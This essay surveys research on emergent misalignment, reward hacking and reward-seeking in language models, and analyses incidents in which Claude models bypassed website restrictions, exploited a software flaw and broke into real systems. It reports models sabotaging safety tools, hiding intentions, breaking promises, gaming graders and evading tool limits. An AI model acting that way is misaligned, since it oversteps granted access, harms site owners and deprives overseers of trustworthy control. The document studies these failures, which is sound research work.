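A developer who doesn't know about the bad examples is unlikely to guess which cue to test, but examining the model's internal activity can help somewhat. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong biases in this activity, and that simple tools can use them to identify the subject of the fine-tuning. These biases may be harder to read when developers train on many subjects at once.

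### Why the lesson is broad

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. A small calculation shows how the data can affect the balance. Let a model's tendency to misbehave be

b + cx

where x is 1 if the prompt evokes coding and 0 otherwise. The general tendency is b, and c is what coding adds to it. Suppose that both start at 0, that fitting the insecure code requires a total of 4, and that training stops at the nearest solution that fits.

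A purely narrow solution, with b = 0 and c = 4, lies at a squared distance of 4² = 16 from the start. The even split, with b = c = 2, is closer, at 2² + 2² = 8, so training arrives there. Half of the misbehaviour then carries over to prompts unrelated to code. Including ordinary conversations in the training data adds the requirement that b = 0.

| Training data | b | c | Tendency without coding cues | Tendency with coding cues |
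|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Insecure code mixed with ordinary conversation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Insecure code, then ordinary conversation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

These results fall in the same order as those of the experiments. After training on insecure code alone, the model misbehaves broadly, but more strongly with coding cues. After mixed training, it misbehaves only when the cue is present. When the ordinary conversations come later, the misbehaviour seen with the cue is weaker. In the last row, c keeps its value because the later examples never test it, just as early goals persisted in agents trained in mazes in several stages.

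The calculation is based on the assumption that one tendency covers all kinds of misbehaviour, which also needs explaining. One explanation is that the model learned characters from its pretraining text. People who sabotage others' code in stories and news reports tend to be malicious in other ways too, so the model can fit the insecure code by taking on a malicious character it has already learned. Wang and colleagues found that features inside models, which they call misaligned persona features, control emergent misalignment. The control experiment with legitimate requests also supports this explanation, because it changed what the code implied about its author but not the code itself.

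However, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on the legitimate requests. When questions had a similar educational framing, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. A single character that the model plays everywhere cannot explain this or the other conditional results, so Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models also learn "conditional personas".

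Another explanation is that the broad trait is a simpler solution than the narrow one, because a model that misbehaves everywhere doesn't have to check the subject first. Soligo and colleagues found that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct representations inside a model, and that fine-tuning produces the broad one by default. This is direct evidence that fine-tuning favours the broad trait, but there could be several reasons for it. For example, a broad trait might also be more stable, so that small changes to the weights disturb it less. The complexity measure that Elliott and colleagues used in mazes depends on how precisely the weights must be set, so it could in principle test this. The simplicity explanation is compatible with the previous one, since a trait may be simple for a model to adopt because pretraining has already taught it the character.

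A remedy called inoculation prompting provides a further test. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, then leave it out in use. If the instruction is enough to make the model misbehave, training has little left to change. As the explanation predicts, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved much better without it. But harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also made the trained model misbehave, though not the original model. The trained model had apparently tied the behaviour to a much broader cue than the researchers intended.

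Misaligned answers were less common when the training answers were closer to what the model would have written itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When prompted with the exact instruction used in training, it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the wrong answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. This also fits the idea that training affects other behaviour less when it has less to change in the model.

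### Cheating that spreads

In their 2025 paper on emergent misalignment from reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied bad behaviour that a model found for itself, whereas researchers chose the bad examples in the insecure code experiments. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, they trained the model on real coding environments from Anthropic's development of its model Claude. The model learned to cheat for reward, and then also hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, none of which it had been trained to do.

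Safety training based on human feedback used chat-like prompts. It removed the misalignment on tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model acted as an agent. This is the same pattern as in the smaller experiments, but in a realistic training process.

Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the instruction breaks an association between cheating and bad character that the model picked up in pretraining. The size of the reduction supports this explanation, because the model still learned to cheat. But they tested the model without the training instruction, so the figures do not show how it would behave if a user's prompt resembled that instruction.

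This case combines two kinds of failure. The cheating came from a badly specified reward, which the model could earn by cheating in the coding environments. Training did not reward sabotage of safety tools, so the sabotage came from how the model generalized. Models can easily find loopholes like those in the coding environments. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers built four games with different loopholes, and models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

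### Learning to please the grader

A model that cheats in reinforcement learning may have learned a few tricks, or it may have learned to work out what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Such a model is hard to tell apart from one that pursues the intended goal, because the two act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

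Their method changes the model's beliefs and checks whether its behaviour follows:

1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents. They describe only what is preferred, not how AI models behave, so the model cannot simply imitate them.
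3. Fine-tune another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use each style.

The contrast between the grader's preferences and the users' preferences is important. If the documents mentioned only the grader, the model might infer that users want the same style and adopt it to please them.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. They made the grader conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law over three matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more often. The results changed comparatively little between versions when the conflict was between two of the other parties, so it is unlikely that later versions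 were just better at absorbing the documents. However, the trend towards the grader was weak or unclear on two of the four main sets of tasks.

Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

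| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief raised the odds of a broken promise by a factor of nearly 70 in the late version, from about 0.1 to 6.7, and by a factor of about 2 in the early version. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap between the columns is therefore more informative than the rates. The same difference between the versions appeared in a task about falsifying reports.

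The method passed most of the checks Højmark and colleagues ran. They trained three models, each to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Models trained to cheat also became more sensitive to the grader. For one coding style, the average gap in its favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

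It is uncertain how general the trend is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two training runs may differ too much for either result to be evidence against the other.

Even o3's sensitivity to the grader could come from more than one goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that would lead a model to do well in training, including seeking reward over a whole task and seeking it for each action. A researcher who studied o3's reasoning, commenting on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, concludes that "we can't tell what it is". The shift in o3 is good evidence that training changed which considerations guide the model, but not that o3 values reward for its own sake.

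### Variety as a remedy and a risk

Why would reward-seeking spread during training? In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If T is the average level of a trait in a model's answers, then one training step changes it by

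Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ = Cov(ωₜ, s)

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. A trait spreads if the answers that show it are the ones that training makes more likely, whether or not the trait earned the reward.

Suppose a model gives four answers equally often, two right and two wrong. A training step multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1.5 and of each wrong one by 0.5, so accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. If only the right answers are flattering, flattery also rises from 50% to 75%. If one right and one wrong answer are flattering, it stays at 50%. Accuracy improves equally in both cases, so a developer who watches only the reward cannot tell which other traits are rising with it. The researchers built a toy model in which reward followed the same course each time but the trait did not.

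Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough.

In a simplified example of the mechanism, training has 1,000 steps, and each step adds 0.01 to the strength of every strategy that works in the current environment. A local habit, such as a trick that passes one particular test, works in only one environment. The strategy of asking what the grader wants works in every environment, but it starts 5 points weaker than a local habit.

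| Number of environments | Gain of each local habit | Gain of the general strategy | Final lead of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.9 |

This works only if practice in one environment really does strengthen the strategy in the others.

More varied levels were the main remedy in the experiments on game-playing agents because the reward in those levels was correct, so that result does not conflict with the prediction. Reward-seeking and the intended goal by definition diverge only where the grader rewards the wrong thing. If the grader errs in 2% of tasks, a model that always does what the developers intend loses reward in those tasks, while a reward-seeking model loses none. Adding more such tasks makes the problem worse.

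When the grader is always right, varied training favours neither reward-seeking nor doing what the developers intend, because both strategies work in every environment. The outcome then depends on inductive bias, including what the model learned in pretraining and how easily it can work out what the developers intend and what the grader rewards. Varied training is therefore still a sound remedy for proxies tied to a place, a colour or a particular test, but it cannot be expected to remove a proxy that adapts to each new environment as well as the intended goal does. Højmark and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend measuring reward-seeking during training as well as after it.

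### Claude's actions on live websites

Outside an experiment, it is harder to tell whether a wrong goal, a lack of skill or a faulty reward is to blame. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

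The workarounds look competent. Finding that a shortened link gets past a filter takes skill, and the skill served a recognizable goal, finishing the task. The submitted form is harder to classify, because a model might send a form without understanding that a real person will receive it. A model that cannot tell a live site from a mock-up lacks an ability it needs to behave well, so its error would count as a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition.

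Choosing between the explanations would require knowing how Claude behaved in training, what scores that behaviour received, and what Claude does once the facts are clear.

| Diagnosis | Behaviour in training | Reward in training | Behaviour once Claude knows the site is real and the restriction is meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | Respects the restrictions it recognizes | Correct | Stops |
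| Badly specified reward | Works around restrictions | Higher for workarounds | Continues |
| Goal misgeneralization | Finishes tasks that seldom set finishing against a restriction | Correct | Continues, although it is able to stop |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) applies a test like the one in the last column to four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. To check whether this false belief explained the attacks, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm, so a mistaken belief was not the whole explanation in that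 case. The test does not show how training had rewarded such behaviour, and the exercise itself required an attack, unlike a request to look something up on a website.

A faulty reward could well explain the website cases. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into their code. If training tasks included restrictions that a model could get around, and the grader checked only whether the task was finished, Claude learned behaviour that training rewarded. If the tasks had no such restrictions, or the grader penalized workarounds correctly, the same behaviour on a live site would be goal misgeneralization. The explanation may also differ between cases, since a fetch tool's limits and a government form have little in common.

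A model being evaluated may act on its guess about what the evaluators want. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. If Claude thought the evaluators wanted it to overcome a website's restriction, it might do so more often in the evaluation than it would for an ordinary user. That cannot explain any cases that arose in Anthropic's internal work.

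Højmark and colleagues' method could distinguish between two of the goals that could explain the workarounds. Anthropic could teach one copy of Claude that graders penalize workarounds while users welcome them, and teach another copy the reverse. Both copies would follow the users' preferences if Claude's goal is to finish the task for its user, and the graders' preferences if its goal is reward.
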